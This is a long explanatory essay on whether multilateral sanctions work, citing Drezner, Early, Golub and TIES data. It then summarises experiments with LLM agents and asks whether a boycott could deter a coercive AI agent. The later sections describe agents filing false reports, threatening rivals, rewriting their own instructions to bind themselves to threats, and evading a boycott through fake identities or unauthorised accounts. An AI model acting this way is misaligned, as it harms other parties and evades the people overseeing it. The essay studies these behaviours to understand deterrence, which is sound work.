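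Drezner calls international cooperation without an organisation "worse than useless", but his data include only about six sizeable coalitions of that kind, which is little support for so strong a verdict on big coalitions. One of the six was probably the grain embargo of 1980, which his source scores as fairly cooperative because it records what governments promised at the outset. Most of the evidence against unorganised cooperation comes from some 21 minor coalitions, whose members held barely more of the target's trade than a lone sender did. The model extends the result to larger coalitions by assuming that each step up in cooperation does equal harm.

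### Governments or smugglers

Drezner considers several reasons why cooperation might fail. He finds no significant evidence that big coalitions are more common in territorial disputes or between old enemies, or that their sanctions last longer, as would be expected if they formed over issues on which the target will never give in. Another possible reason is that a coalition formed around a principle can't compromise. The coalition against Iraq, for example, could not let it keep two islands. But appeals to sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer either.

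The remaining explanation is weak enforcement, which could come from private firms smuggling or from governments changing their minds. Each step up in cooperation adds about 0.7% of national product to the target's loss, and having an organisation makes no significant difference to this. If smuggling were the main problem, recruiting more governments without an organisation to police their traders would add little to the loss. Yet organised coalitions win larger concessions for the same loss. Drezner concludes that organisations help mainly by keeping governments from leaving and by convincing the target that they won't leave.

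This is an argument by elimination, because his data do not record which governments left and when. The loss figures are also estimates based on disrupted trade, so they could have missed the smuggling. To test for this, he checks whether the estimated loss predicts concessions less well in unorganised coalitions, where smuggling should be worst, and finds that it predicts them slightly better.

He gives a plausible reason why organisations keep governments in a sanctions coalition. Leaving an informal coalition weakens only that coalition, but defying an organisation also damages a body that the government values for other purposes. In 1993–94 Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without the United Nations, partly because Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links with an association of Korean residents. A UN mandate would have made those links much less of an obstacle. In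 1999 a Yugoslav official admitted that Belgrade had held out against NATO's bombing because it expected the alliance to split.

But the Yugoslav case also suggests a rival explanation. The United States went to NATO for a mandate because it might have failed to get one from the Security Council. If governments take their disputes to whichever organisation already agrees with them, organisational support may only be a sign that a coalition was already firm. Drezner's figures can't separate these explanations, and both are probably partly true.

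His tables also show, though he says little about it, that targets were significantly more likely to get help from a third country when they faced a larger coalition. Outsiders may have stepped in because the coalition created an opening for them, or bitter disputes may have attracted helpers on both sides. Surprisingly, this help made no significant difference to the size of the concessions.

### Counting the helpers properly

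Early attributed this odd result to bad measurement. Nearly every test had recorded whether a target had a black knight as a single yes or no for the whole episode. This treated a patron who gave support from the first day the same as one who began in the tenth year, and it left out firms that traded for profit.

*Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In*, a summary of Early's 2011 article, describes the measure he used instead. For 96 American sanctions between 1950 and 2006, he recorded how much sanctions-busting trade each target had each year and whether politics or profit motivated it. His statistical method treats the target conceding and the sender giving up as competing ways a sanction can end, and estimates the chance of each as time passes.

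The old yes-or-no measure again made no difference by itself. Political helpers seriously reduced a sanction's chances only when commercial traders were also active. This seems reasonable, since aid gives a target money to buy goods from traders. But trade can do damage without a patron. In Early's later book, as the opening section described, a single large commercial buster made success less likely. According to Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Busted Sanctions*, sanctions also worked less well on targets whose foreign aid was growing and better on those whose aid was shrinking.

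*Allies Are More Likely to Bust Sanctions, New Analysis Shows* summarises Early's 2009 study of 77 sanctions between 1950 and 1990. Trade ties with the target predicted sanctions busting much better than strategic calculation did, and the sender's close allies were more likely than other countries to bust its sanctions. Early argues that the sender needs its allies for other things, so they can ignore its complaints and firms can safely set up in allied countries.

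Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, objects that allies trade a lot with each other even without sanctions. Suppose a pact between Canada and Turkey makes their trade a third higher every year than it would otherwise be. When the United States sanctions Turkey, Canada will look like an unusually large trading partner even if it does nothing new. An alliance explains sanctions busting only if it increases trade by more once the sanctions start. Golub therefore compares trade between the same two countries with and without American sanctions, from 1950 to 2006. He also keeps the years in which two countries traded nothing, which many earlier trade studies had to drop because they used logarithms and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

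Several of Early's findings change. The target's allies did not help it by trading more. During the Cold War, a pact with the target normally raised trade by about 37%, but only by about 15% when the target was under American sanctions. Countries that did a large share of their trade with the target did not increase that trade significantly, which also contradicts the simple version of the commercial explanation. After the Cold War, weak countries were more likely than strong ones to bust American sanctions.

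The finding about the sender's allies holds only for the years after 1991. For a country that did 1% of its trade with the target, a pact with the United States raised that trade by about 24% in ordinary years and by about 42% under American sanctions. Nearly all of the difference came from sales to the target, where the effect of the pact rose from about 17% to 49%. Purchases from the target hardly changed. So allies were replacing American exporters, as the grain exporters did in 1980. The result for sales holds when Golub changes his method, but the result for total trade does not. He also admits that he may not have fully ruled out that trade leads to alliances rather than the reverse.

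### Small clubs and large ones

Early and Robert Spice then studied which organisations restrain their own members. Early reports the results in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions*, in Cato Unbound. Across 164 sanctions between 1950 and 2002, members of the European Union and the Arab League were much less likely to bust sanctions that their own organisation had imposed. When the EU had not imposed the sanctions, its members were more likely than other countries to bust them. Sanctions by the United Nations, the Organization of American States and the main African organisation had no such restraining effect on their members.

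Early and Spice attribute the better results of the EU and the Arab League to their small size. A small organisation can watch its members more closely and pay off those that waver, and its members are more likely to agree. The EU also differs from the UN in that its sanctions are law in every member state and national customs officers enforce them. The Arab League has no such system and did just as well, which supports the argument about size, but two organisations are very few to generalise from.

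These findings are hard to reconcile with Drezner's. He argues that organisations work by keeping member governments from resuming trade, and he does not distinguish between them. If UN sanctions leave members' trade unchanged, the benefit he finds either comes mostly from the smaller organisations or arises in some other way. For example, a UN mandate might persuade the target that the sanctions will outlast any one government. Rhodesia and Iraq fit that explanation fairly well, since both embargoes leaked for years but the UN orders stayed in force.

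### A better result for coalitions

In 2009 Bapat and T. Clifton Morgan repeated the comparison on the first version of TIES, which had 888 cases, and found that multilateral sanctions work more often than unilateral ones. The updated TIES data show the same pattern. Among cases with a clear lead sender, 56% of the 285 multilateral ones succeeded, against 35% of the 1,040 unilateral ones.

Bapat and Morgan also found that the advantage depends on how many issues are at stake and whether an institution is involved. Suppose two governments sanction a country, one over its weapons programme and the other over unpaid debts. The target can pay the debts so that the second government lifts its sanctions, leaving the first to continue alone. It can't divide them this way if both care only about the weapons. Walentek, in *Instrumental or Symbolic*, explains that coalitions with several demands should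 therefore do better than lone senders only if an international organisation holds them together. He warns that TIES has few cases of this kind, so a handful of coding errors could produce the result.

The findings may conflict with those of earlier studies for several reasons. TIES is about eight times as large as the older collection, includes threats, and contains many trade disputes in which a compromise counts as a success. The older collection consists mostly of more serious disputes. Multilateral sanctions could easily do well in the TIES cases and badly in the older collection.

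The choice of statistical model matters too. Bapat and colleagues list four earlier studies of multilateral cooperation, each with different controls. Two found that it helps, one that it does nothing and one (Drezner's) that it hurts. To test which findings were robust, they took eighteen proposed factors and ran a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. Only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target reliably raised the chance of success for both threats and imposed sanctions, while having several senders did not. This probably doesn't count against coalitions, because one of the main ways partners could help is by making the costs severe. Comparing sanctions with equal costs hides that contribution, as it does in Drezner's model.

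Walentek turns the question round and asks why governments join coalitions at all. Suppose that a government pays a cost $c$ if it joins and gains $b$ if its partner joins. In a single encounter each does better by staying out. If they will meet again with probability $w$ after every round, and each will stop cooperating once the other has cheated, a faithful partner can expect $(b-c)/(1-w)$ in total, while a cheat gets $b$ once and then nothing. Cooperation pays when

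$$w\ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

If joining lowers a government's payoff by 2 and a partner's help raises it by 5, the chance of meeting again must be at least 40% for cooperation to last. Reputation can also sustain cooperation between strangers, provided there is at least a 40% chance that others know a government's record.

Walentek's tests on TIES support both mechanisms. Senders were more likely to attract partners if they had stood by earlier sanctions or had long belonged to the organisation coordinating the current ones. Long membership seems to matter mainly for senders with a poor record, since those with a good record find partners either way. These tests cover only how coalitions form, and a sender that attracts partners may still fail to change the target's behaviour.

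### Successes that nobody records

Studying only imposed sanctions can make coalitions look less effective than lone senders when they are actually more effective. Suppose a strong coalition threatens 100 targets. Sixty give in to the threat, and eight of the other 40 give in after sanctions start. A lone sender also threatens 100 targets. Twenty give in to the threat, and 24 of the other 80 give in later. The coalition has won 68 disputes and the lone sender 44, but a study of only the imposed sanctions would find success rates of 20% for the coalition and 30% for the lone sender. Bapat and colleagues make this argument about international institutions, whose threats may be so credible that only the most stubborn targets face sanctions. TIES was built largely to deal with this problem.

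A sender's reluctance to enforce its own sanctions can also distort the sample. Bapat and Kwon's *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2015) argues that a sender that trades little with the target can't hurt it much. One that trades a lot can, but it has reason to go easy on its own firms, which would lose their market to foreign rivals. A target should fear a sender with a moderate amount of trade and concede before any sanctions start. According to *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of lecture notes, governments therefore impose sanctions mostly where trade with the target is either too small or too large for them to work. Partners may help here even if they don't raise the target's costs, because each rival supplier that joins is one fewer to take the sender's customers, which makes it easier for the sender to enforce its own rules.

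Coalitions may also form over harder disputes. Recruiting partners takes a lot of diplomacy, so governments may do it only when the stakes are high, and the target is then likely to care just as much. Drezner's tests count somewhat against this, but he concedes that nobody can observe a target's resolve directly, and an old enmity or a disputed border is only a rough sign of it. Coalitions could instead form over easier disputes, since sanctioning a weak and friendless target costs little and many governments will readily join in. Which effect is larger is unclear.

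Some sanctions may not be meant to change the target's behaviour. Walentek describes research by Taehee Whang, which found that sanctions raised American presidents' approval ratings between 1948 and 1999 whatever they did to the target. Walentek's own evidence favours the view that governments cooperate to make sanctions more effective. But if a president mainly wanted to look firm, a dataset that records the sanction as a failure measures it against the wrong goal.

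The famous cases are a skewed sample too. Morgan and colleagues point out that early scholars concluded that sanctions don't work after writing mostly about cases that had become prominent because they dragged on without success. Italy, Rhodesia and Iraq all attracted attention partly for that reason. A dispute that ended after a single joint warning from a dozen governments would rarely be the subject of a book.

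No dataset measures deterrence, because a state that decides against an invasion after seeing what happened to the last invader leaves no case to code. The TIES researchers faced a similar problem with American laws that threaten sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear weapon or sponsors terrorists. Such a law is technically a standing threat against every state, and counting every state that obeys it as a success would make threats look absurdly effective. The researchers therefore open a case only when a country is already breaking the law or begins to break it. A government that quietly drops a bomb programme because of such a law does not appear in the data.

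## Experiments in which AI agents punish or avoid one another

Researchers can run the same dispute between AI agents hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, which is impossible with a historical embargo such as the one on Iraq. The agents in these experiments are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Each agent gets a prompt with the rules of a small game and what the others have done. Several of the games let agents fine, shun or expel one that misbehaves. None of the experiments described here varies how many agents refuse to join in the punishment and then measures what the target earns, so their evidence on leakage is indirect.

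### Fines

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone puts in everything, but each player does better by keeping its own money and taking a share of what the others put in.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds, testing one model at a time. Each round, an agent got 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. Agents also chose each round between a group that allowed fines and rewards and one that did not. In the first group, an agent could pay 1 token to fine another member 3 or to give another member 1. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if no one contributed.

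A fine destroys 4 tokens in total, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The agents' losses to fines, shown in the last column, can therefore be calculated from the average contributions and payoffs.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with fines | Fines per reward | Tokens lost to fines, per agent and round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
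| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 10.6 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The o1-mini agents gradually stopped contributing. The o3-mini agents contributed a fair amount but fined each other so heavily that they earned 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. The o3-mini and o1-preview results each come from a single run. People fined more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

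Fining an agent did not stop anyone from dealing with it. The fined agent still received an equal share of the pot, and the others could not keep track of it because the agents' names changed every round. It could also move to the group without fines, which the o1-mini agents chose 72% of the time.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with four agents and ten rounds on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The option to fine other agents lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53% of the agents' money, whereas it usually raises contributions among people. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on fines. Two models never fined anyone, and their contributions did not change.

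One possible reason is that the agents fine the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents at some model sizes fined high contributors more than low ones, although the 32-billion-parameter model did the reverse. When players could fine each other, people in the human version contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, while the agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 fewer. A boycott that punishes cooperative agents as often as its target would not deter anyone.

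### Refusing to help

The donor game is closer to a boycott. In each pair, one player can give up some money so that the other receives more than the donor lost, and the two never meet again. A donor gains only if others learn of the gift and are generous in return, so the natural punishment for a stingy player is to give it nothing.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played 12 rounds of a game in which a donor gave units to a recipient, who received twice that amount. Each agent started with 10 units. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. The six richest agents then moved on to the next game with six new agents that had read their strategies, and this continued for ten generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents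 grew more generous over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became less generous.

In a second version, a donor could also spend some of its money to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents did it in 1.65%, with little effect. Claude agents ended up richer but punished in only 0.06% of encounters, about four out of 7,200, so the punishments themselves can hardly explain the gain. The threat of punishment may have helped, but the gain could also be due to chance, since Claude's results varied a lot between runs. Without punishment, Claude agents became cooperative in the three runs that began with average donations of 50% or more, but not in the two that began at 44% and 47%.

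Vallinder and Hughes also describe second-order free riders, players that give to everyone, including those who never give. Their gifts help the stingy players keep going, just as an outsider to a boycott helps its target keep going. For cooperation to last, players must refuse to help those who behave badly, and the others must not hold that refusal against them. The experiment measured how rich the agents became, which doesn't show how much the stingy ones received.

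Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced the record of past gifts with gossip. After each encounter, the recipient sent everyone a message about how the donor had behaved. Without gossip, agents running on six of the eight models never gave anything. With it, five models gave at least 94% of the time, and the lowest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave 60% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then added a greedy agent that never gave and never sent a message. The others helped it less the more they encountered it. This experiment comes closest to measuring leakage, because it tracks how often agents still help a known target. But all the other agents were free to stop helping, so it can't show how much the target would gain from a fixed number of outsiders who never joined the boycott. In another test, two agents gave nothing, praised each other and spread false criticism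 of the rest. With most models, the pair ended up poorer than the agents they criticized.

A donor saves money by refusing to help the greedy agent, but a seller that joins a trade boycott loses profit. Agents that shun a stingy player might therefore still sell to a coercive one that pays a premium.

### Cutting ties and expulsion

Agents can also choose whom to meet. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, using 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. One of their three games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, but a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. After each meeting, agents rated their partner, could gossip about it, and decided whether to stay in contact.

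In the last five rounds, 93% of choices were cooperative, compared with 9% when agents could neither rate nor gossip. The gap was also wide in a game about saving energy (85% against 19%) and in an investment game (98% against 17%). Ratings had a larger effect than gossip. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was still 90% without gossip but fell to 46% without ratings. Gossip probably matters more in the donor game because partners there never meet again and cannot learn about each other from experience.

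In the example networks that Ren and colleagues show, agents with low ratings end up with few or no contacts. Ren and colleagues do not count how many agents kept dealing with a defector after others had dropped it. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was praise, so warnings about a bad partner might spread slowly.

An authority that runs a whole market can stop everyone in it from dealing with the target. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three such systems, in which agents advertised products on social media, competed for chatbot users or fished a shared lake. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules. An agent removed from the system earned nothing from then on, and there was no leakage because there was nobody outside to deal with. No coalition of states has had that kind of control over a target's trade.

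Ye and Steinhardt made half of the agents bad, by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or by instructing them to win at all costs. At first, any report led to removal. The agents trained on harmful material filed false reports against their rivals, and in the social media and chatbot systems the honest agents disappeared almost as fast as the bad ones. In the fishing system, where overfishing by rivals also hurt the bad agents, their reports were mostly accurate. A few bad agents threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to file reports, so the power to exclude can itself be used to coerce.

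The most reliable remedy was to give less weight to agents that had filed false reports. An agent with $v$ confirmed reports and $f$ false ones has the weight

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

A new agent starts with a weight of 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check by another model. If $k$ is 3, one false report cuts the weight to 1/3 and a second cuts it to 1/6. The agent needs six confirmed reports to make up for a false one. Ye and Steinhardt score each method by how much better it separates bad agents from good ones than random removal, which scores 1. Against the badly trained agents, removing everyone reported scored 1.33 in social media, 1.10 in the chatbot system and 3.14 in fishing. The weighted method scored 2.76, 2.39 and 4.47.

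### An experiment that would measure leakage

Suppose 20 agents sell the same part to one buyer, the target, which buys 20 parts a round at a price of 1. Each part is worth 2 to the target, so honest trade earns it 20 a round. The target also makes a binding threat to wreck the business of an agent outside this market unless that agent pays it 7 a round, and the victim pays. The target treats its 20 suppliers fairly, and they all know about the threat. A part costs 0.5 to make, so a supplier loses 0.5 in profit on each sale it refuses.

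The target should be a simple program so that every group of suppliers faces the same behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used scripted opponents for the same reason. The outsiders should be suppliers programmed to always sell, and the researchers would raise their number from 0 to 20 in steps. The remaining suppliers would be language models that decide each round whether to sell. The main outcome would be the target's earnings compared with the 20 it would earn without threatening anyone.

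The table gives the target's earnings per round, including the 7 from its victim, when each supplier can make at most 2 or at most 5 parts.

| Suppliers refusing | Earnings if each can make 2 | Earnings if each can make 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 10 | 27 | 27 |
| 14 | 19 | 27 |
| 17 | 13 | 22 |
| 18 | 11 | 17 |
| 20 | 7 | 7 |

If half of the suppliers refuse, the target loses nothing, because the others make up the difference. Making the target's threat unprofitable takes 14 refusals if each supplier can make 2 parts and 18 if each can make 5. In the second case, 17 would be enough if the remaining suppliers raised their price to 1.25, because they would take part of the target's gain.

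These numbers are arithmetic. The experiment would measure how many of the free agents refuse, and whether they keep refusing when they see outsiders making money. After a few rounds the target should offer one refuser 25% more, because a boycott that nobody has been tempted to break may be much weaker than it looks. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a similar problem with pricing agents. Two agents may both charge high prices even though neither would punish the other for undercutting it, so high prices alone cannot show whether either would. The paper trained agents against a rival that cheated, and only four of nine training runs produced an agent that enforced the high price.

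The experiment would need a comparison group in which the target makes no threats, since some models refuse deals for no clear reason. It should also mix models from different developers. Most of the experiments above ran one model at a time, so they could not show whether one company's agents would take the deals that another's refused.

### How far the results carry over

Bin Tareaf found that listing the two options in the opposite order cut cooperation among Qwen3-14B agents by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs were identical. Asking Qwen3-8B agents to reason step by step cut it by 99 points. He concludes that experiments on groups of such agents can support only exploratory claims. Anyone who ran the leakage experiment would need to repeat it with different wordings before trusting the result.

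Agents also often ignore the payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can refuse, in which case both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, which made refusing any smaller offer worthwhile. Only one of the twelve models, the one trained to reason, switched from refusing to accepting at 40. Qwen3-8B agents accepted every offer, even 10 points. In the normal version, Gemma-2 agents refused nearly every offer, although accepting always earned them points. Agents like these might keep up a boycott that leaves them worse off or abandon one for no gain.

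Reasoning models may be more predictable. Zhu and colleagues found that these models gave when reputation made giving worthwhile and mostly stopped when it did not. If that holds for trade, they would join a boycott when it was profitable and otherwise accept the premium the target offered for trade. The evidence is thin, because it comes from models that newer ones have replaced and from games in which refusing lost the agent nothing.

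Other studies suggest that some models punish readily. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), GPT-4o agents without an assigned personality punished every time, whereas people vary in whether they punish. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared 4,068 agents with 1,017 people in a game where a bystander can pay to punish an unfair split, and concludes that the models put emotion before cost. But a deployed agent spends its owner's money and follows its owner's instructions. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B agents stopped cooperating entirely when told to be self-interested.

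The target in these games cannot return under a new name either. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single agent that sells under several identities in a simulated market. An agent with several identities could keep buying from suppliers that had sincerely agreed to refuse it.

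## Whether a boycott of a coercive AI agent could hold

An agent makes a coercive commitment when it binds itself in advance to carry out a threat unless others give way. Suppose an agent working for a haulage firm rewrites its own instructions so that it will undercut a smaller rival at a loss for a year unless the rival hands over its best customer. The losses would hurt the haulage firm too, so an ordinary bully might be bluffing. But this agent can no longer back down, so a rival that knows this does better to give way.

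Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how agents could race to make such commitments. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone it expects to give in, and gives in to threats it believes. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time, but if both do this at once, they crash. Because committing first can win, each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, and perhaps before it has thought very hard.

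Among people, reputation usually keeps this in check, since a child who hands over his lunch money invites more demands. Kokotajlo doubts that reputation would restrain powerful AI systems as effectively. A program could bind itself permanently by changing its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. Some systems might also be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain the problem is a big one. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that the tools that let agents trust one another's promises would also make their threats credible.

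Everyone else could agree to stop dealing with any agent that makes a coercive commitment. An agent that expected this would lose more by committing than it could extort. But to deter a commitment, the agreement has to come first, and the agent has to know about it. Russia could still withdraw from Ukraine in return for relief from sanctions, whereas an agent that has really bound itself can't give way, however much it loses from the boycott. Once the agent has committed, a boycott can only weaken it and warn others. An agent in a commitment race may even avoid finding out about the agreement so that the threat of a boycott can't sway it.

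### Who would refuse, and what

An agent's operator is the person or firm it works for, and its developer is the company that trained the model it runs on. Both could withhold something from a coercive agent, as could the companies that rent out computers and process payments.

| Who refuses | What they withhold | Where the target could turn |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents and their operators | Trade, data and services | Operators that have not joined |
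| Model developers | Access to the model the agent runs on | A rival's model, or one it can download |
| Cloud companies | Computing power | A smaller provider, or its own machines |
| Banks and payment firms | The means to pay and be paid | Other banks, or cryptocurrency |

An agent's operator normally pays its bills, so boycotting the agent in practice means boycotting the operator. That is fair if the operator ordered the threat or could have stopped it. If the threat resulted from the developer's training, the operator may have known nothing about it, and other operators' agents may soon make similar threats.

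An agent can depend on one supplier far more than any state does. Iraq still had its farms, army and police under the embargo, but an agent that runs on a single company's servers stops when the company closes the account, with no need for a coalition. Extortion is also a crime almost everywhere, so a known operator in a country with working courts has more to fear from the police than from a boycott. Boycotts matter in the remaining cases, such as when nobody can identify or reach the operator, or when the threat may be legal, like the haulage agent's.

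Developers could make a boycott easy to join. A company that trains its model to refuse deals with listed agents commits every copy of the model at once, whereas the League had to rely on some fifty governments to pass their own measures. If a few large developers agreed, a boycott could cover most of the market from the start. However, operators can give their agents other instructions, and in the laboratory games some models stopped cooperating when researchers told them to be self-interested.

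### How many would have to refuse

Suppose that an operator spends $100,000 a month on computing power, access to a model and the services of other agents, and that its agent's threats bring in another $30,000. A boycott that raises its costs by 30% cancels the gain, because what used to cost $100,000 now costs $130,000. If coercion is worth a fraction $g$ of the target's spending, the cost formula from the opening section implies that the participation share $s$ must satisfy

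$$s>1-(1+g)^{-(\sigma-1)}.$$

| Value of coercion, as a share of the target's spending | Participation needed, $\sigma=5$ | Participation needed, $\sigma=11$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 61% |
| 15% | 43% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 85% | 99.1% |
| 100% | 94% | 99.9% |

The boycott can deter coercion worth 30% if no more than about a third of the market is outside it when $\sigma$ is 5, or no more than 7% when $\sigma$ is 11.

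The value 11 is illustrative and nearly twice the elasticity that Clayton and colleagues assume for ordinary goods, but many digital services are probably at least that interchangeable. An agent that needs a document translated or a server for an hour can send the same request to a different company, with no shipping and often little retraining. New routes to Russia through Kyrgyzstan took two to four months to appear, while an agent might switch suppliers within hours. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the best freely downloadable models can now do many of the same programming and agent tasks as the leading commercial ones. An agent that depends on one company's private data or needs the best model would find it much harder to switch, and the lower thresholds would apply to it.

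The table assumes that the boycott starts immediately and that the coalition catches every agent that makes threats. If it catches only half of them, it has to raise the costs of those it catches by 60% to offset a 30% gain from coercion. With $\sigma=11$, that takes 99.1% participation.

Victims can lower the participation threshold by refusing some demands. Suppose that two agents can share a gain of $10, that an even split is fair, and that one of them commits to accepting no less than $6. If the other agrees slightly less than five times in six, the agent making the demand can expect slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. The victim also loses, since it expects about $3.30 instead of the $4 it would get by giving in, but it can refuse without anyone else's help. If victims' refusals cut the value of coercion from 30% of spending to 15%, the boycott needs 75% participation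 instead of 93%.

Higher prices from outsiders would also help. If the suppliers that stay out of the boycott all charge the target 10% more, the thresholds for coercion worth 30% fall to 49% and 81%. But serving one more software customer costs a supplier almost nothing beyond the computing power, so a target with several outsiders to choose from may not pay much of a premium. As with American oil and Italy, the outsiders' spare capacity matters more than their usual share of the trade. A single agent needs so little that almost any outsider could serve it.

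### Models that nobody can withdraw

A boycott cannot recall an open-weight model, since the target may already have downloaded it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of ability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for download in April 2026, scored 151.6, a little above GPT-5, released the previous August.

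An agent that loses access to the best closed model in January could therefore expect to download one about as good in May. By then its rivals would have something better, which might matter more in a contest of threats than in ordinary trade. The lag is longer for some threats. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. But an agent whose model is behind the best can still make a threat worth fearing. The same list reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

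An operator facing a boycott can run an open-weight model on its own computers, much as a sanctioned state can produce goods at home, and this limits how much a boycott can raise its costs. If running everything itself would raise the operator's costs by 25%, then even a boycott that every supplier joined could raise them by no more than 25%, and coercion worth 30% of its original costs would still be profitable. The limit is falling for modest tasks. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before.

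The target of a boycott could also turn to rival developers. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If these eight firms were the whole market, a boycott by the two American firms would cover 91% of it. With $\sigma=11$, that would raise the target's costs by 27%, just short of the 30% needed. Revenue is a poor measure of what the Chinese firms could supply, because many people use their downloadable models without paying them. The Chinese firms would also have little reason to enforce an American definition of coercion.

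Unlike Iraq, an AI agent can also trade under other names, by opening new accounts or making copies of itself that trade separately. If 99% of suppliers join a boycott and $\sigma$ is 11, the target's costs should rise by 58%. If the target can buy from a quarter of the members under other names, its costs rise by only about 15%. People also get into restricted models without permission, for example through other people's accounts, and a boycotted operator would have strong reason to do the same.

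### Who owns the computers

The supply of computing power is far more concentrated than the supply of models. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If they had the same share of the rental market and all refused to rent to the target, the target's costs would rise by 36% with $\sigma=5$ and by 13% with $\sigma=11$. The five companies could therefore deter coercion worth 30% on their own if $\sigma=5$, but would need nearly everyone else to join them if $\sigma=11$.

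They may not manage even that, since they use much of this computing power for their own products instead of renting it out. But the boycott would reach further if they also refused to sell to smaller cloud companies that serve the target, and if the chip makers refused too. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. About 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the US government alone could order much of the boycott by law.

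### What the chip controls let through

The American controls on AI chips are the closest real test of whether a coalition can withhold computing power. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI computing before the controls. Losing a supplier of that size would raise costs by 78% with $\sigma=5$ and by 26% with $\sigma=11$. But Nvidia kept selling weaker chips designed to comply with the rules, so China never lost the whole 90%.

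Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. The 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the United States had tightened its export controls again.

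Epoch reaches the figure in two ways. First, it adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get 530,000. This result depends heavily on a guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion, that about a quarter of the smuggling comes to light. Second, it multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by what each is likely to sell, which gives 700,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria earlier estimated 452,000, but his estimate is not independent of Epoch's because both used the same think-tank study of dealers.

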